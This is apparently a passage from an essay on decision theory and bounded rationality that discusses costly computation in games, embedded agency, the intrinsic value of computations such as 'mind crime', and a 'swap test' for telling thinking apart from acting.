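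Thinking can affect other people's choices even if they don't observe it, provided they know how much it reduces the thinker's payoff. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, analyse games in which a player's computation can reduce their own payoff. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with equal probabilities. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose also that 1 point is deducted for following a fixed choice and 2 for choosing at random. Against a random opponent, choosing at random earns 0 − 2 = −2 on average, while always playing rock earns 0 − 1 = −1. Each player would therefore rather make a fixed choice. But if one always plays rock, the other should always play paper, so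 the first should switch to scissors, and so on. With these deductions, the game has no equilibrium.

In another of their examples, both players benefit when thinking lowers their scores. They play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets −5. If they play a known number of rounds, defecting is better in the last round whatever the other player does. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so defecting is better there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. When thinking doesn't lower their scores, the only equilibrium outcome is that both players always defect.

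Now suppose that a player who uses memory loses 0.25 points. The strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each player sees that move, so tit for tat needs no memory. Ignoring that loss, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds. Suppose there are 20 rounds, and each point in round m counts as 0.9ᵐ points. Defecting in the last round gains 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24 points, which is less than the 0.25 lost by using memory. Neither player has a reason to count, so both playing tit for tat is an equilibrium, and each earns about 23.7 points.

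If memory carried no penalty for either player, both would return to always defecting, and each would earn about −23.7. If only one player's penalty were removed, that player could defect in the last round and gain 0.24, while the other would lose 0.97. Under Good's theorem, an agent deciding alone doesn't expect to lose by thinking when thinking carries no penalty. In this game, lowering the penalty for thinking hurts both players because each one's cooperation depends on the other not keeping count.

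Halpern and Pass argue that memory costs could explain why people often cooperate in games with a fixed number of rounds. One could test this by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they cooperate less. The costs need independent evidence because, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, suitable costs can make any computable set of strategies an equilibrium. In their model, players know the cost of every strategy, and choosing the best one costs them nothing.

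Most of these results are compatible with the separation condition, since using memory reduces an agent's payoff. But single-agent theory assumes that the rest of the world doesn't respond to this reduction, and an opponent does. Halpern and Pass's general model also allows one player's payoff to depend directly on another's computation, for example when a player cares only about finishing first.

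Prediction creates a further difficulty. Schwarz considers an agent that doesn't know the state of the outside world but can calculate whether to go left or right. To work out the expected utility of calculating, Schwarz assumes that the calculation's result is statistically independent of that state. The agent's own probabilities and utilities determine the result, so Schwarz writes that exceptions "seem highly unusual".

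One exception is a guard who runs a copy of the agent's program in advance and blocks whichever of two roads the copy chooses. If the agent thinks its choice is independent of the guard's position, it expects to get through half the time, but it never does. It would do better to toss a coin. The guard's position depends on how the agent chooses a road as well as on which road it takes, so the calculation fails the swap test. People rarely face such an opponent, but programs can because they are easy to copy.

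### The agent is part of the world it reasons about

Even without an opponent, one can object that the agent was never separate from its environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring formalized this objection in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where the environment runs the agent's program and can modify it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare two kinds of agent. One is like a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controls and whose mind the game can't affect. The other, like every real agent, lives inside the world it is trying to understand and is made of the same materials as everything else.

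An embedded agent has no fixed boundary between its thoughts and the world. *Making decisions in a real computer* considers an agent that controls a computer's network traffic. Calculating the expected utility of sending each bit would require ten billion decisions a second. The agent could instead use software that sends the most important data first, but this takes more than 30 instructions per bit, which lowers the maximum speed. Choosing which program controls the network is purely an internal change, yet it affects which messages go out and when. It fails the swap test, so we count it as a physical action.

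An embedded agent can't hold a complete model of its world. The world includes the agent, so the model would have to include the agent's model, which would have to include a model of itself, and so on. Any model that fits in the agent's memory must leave something out, and the physical effect of the agent's own thinking is convenient to omit.

An agent that knows its own program faces a stranger problem. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take $5 or $10 and decides by proving theorems about what will happen. Suppose it proves that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the agent can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It might then take the $5 because of this proof. The agent no longer has a sensible way to compare what different actions would be worth, which it must do to value a computation.

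Working planners avoid the problem by treating the action as a free input. A chess program tries each move in its model without predicting which one its own code will select. This deliberately restores the boundary, and a chess programmer loses almost nothing by ignoring the chance that a stray particle could flip a bit in the program's memory. The objection is much more serious for an agent that can rewrite its own code or shares a computer with programs that can alter its memory. Bounded optimality addresses only part of the objection, because it evaluates the whole program on a real machine but still treats the program as separate from the environment.

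### Computations that might matter in themselves

The separation condition also requires the agent not to care which computation it ran. Someone who enjoys crosswords does care, because solving one is worth something to them even if it never affects anything they do. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* discusses agents whose utility depends on their own internal states as well as agents whose utility depends only on the environment. For an agent of the first kind, the net value of a computation needs another term:

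V(S) = benefit(S) − TC(|S|) + W(S)

W(S) is what running S is worth in itself, whatever action follows.

Such an agent may be able to raise its utility by changing its mind instead of its situation. Sezener mentions the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without learning anything about them. If that counts as a computation, the formulas for improving a choice don't apply, because they assume the agent's goals stay the same while it thinks.

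W(S) could also be negative for moral reasons. Suppose an agent prepares for a negotiation by simulating the other person in so much detail that the simulation has its own interests and can suffer. The harm then happens during the computation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Analysing that person's past offers might take just as long and lead to the same decision without harming anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

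Whether any computation could have interests is disputed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea, includes one about time. An algorithm is a series of steps that stays the same however long each step takes. The paper quotes Shiller, who asks what would happen if someone paused a computation midway through an experience for 1,000 years. Would the experience last 1,000 years, or would the subject feel nothing during the pause? An agent that regularly suspends and resumes its computations would need to answer this question to estimate W(S). It is reasonable to assume that W(S) is zero for a route planner, but nobody knows how to calculate it for a detailed simulation of a person.

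### A modelling choice or a mistake?

Kirsh and Maglio's pairs of states can describe any of the Tetris moves without first classifying them as thinking or acting. Separating the two is still useful because it greatly reduces the planner's work. If the world and the agent's beliefs can each be in 1,000 states, a planner that considers every combination has a million pairs to consider. If thinking can't affect the world, and the world stays still in the meantime, the planner can hold the physical state fixed while it thinks and consider only the 1,000 belief states.

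On this view, the distinction between thinking and acting is a modelling choice that doesn't have to correspond to anything in physics. *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?* supports this by arguing that a natural process counts as a computation only when we use it to work with our thoughts. A tree's shadow moves as regularly as a sundial's, but it tells the time only for someone who reads it that way.

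The bad designs that critics can point to come from drawing the line around the machine, so that everything inside counts as thinking and everything outside as acting. A planner that considers only moves that bring it closer to its physical goal will never move a Tetris shape to the wall and back to check its column. An agent that treats every tool call as thought may send an email without considering who will read it. The swap test draws the line by effects instead, so it classifies the Tetris check, the notepad and the network software correctly.

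The critics have a stronger case when the content of a computation has consequences of its own, as with the guard with a copied program and the simulated person. The swap test shows that something is wrong in those cases but doesn't supply a better model. The agent needs a larger model that includes the guard, or an estimate of W(S).

How much an agent can lose by ignoring a computation's side effects depends on how large they could be. Suppose one computation seems better than another by 5 points before counting side effects. If their side effects could differ by at most 1 point, they can't change which computation the agent should run. If they could differ by 10 points, they might. Erasing a customer's records could do far more harm than most answers are worth, so an agent should treat a command that could erase them as a physical action, even when it runs the command only to look something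 up.
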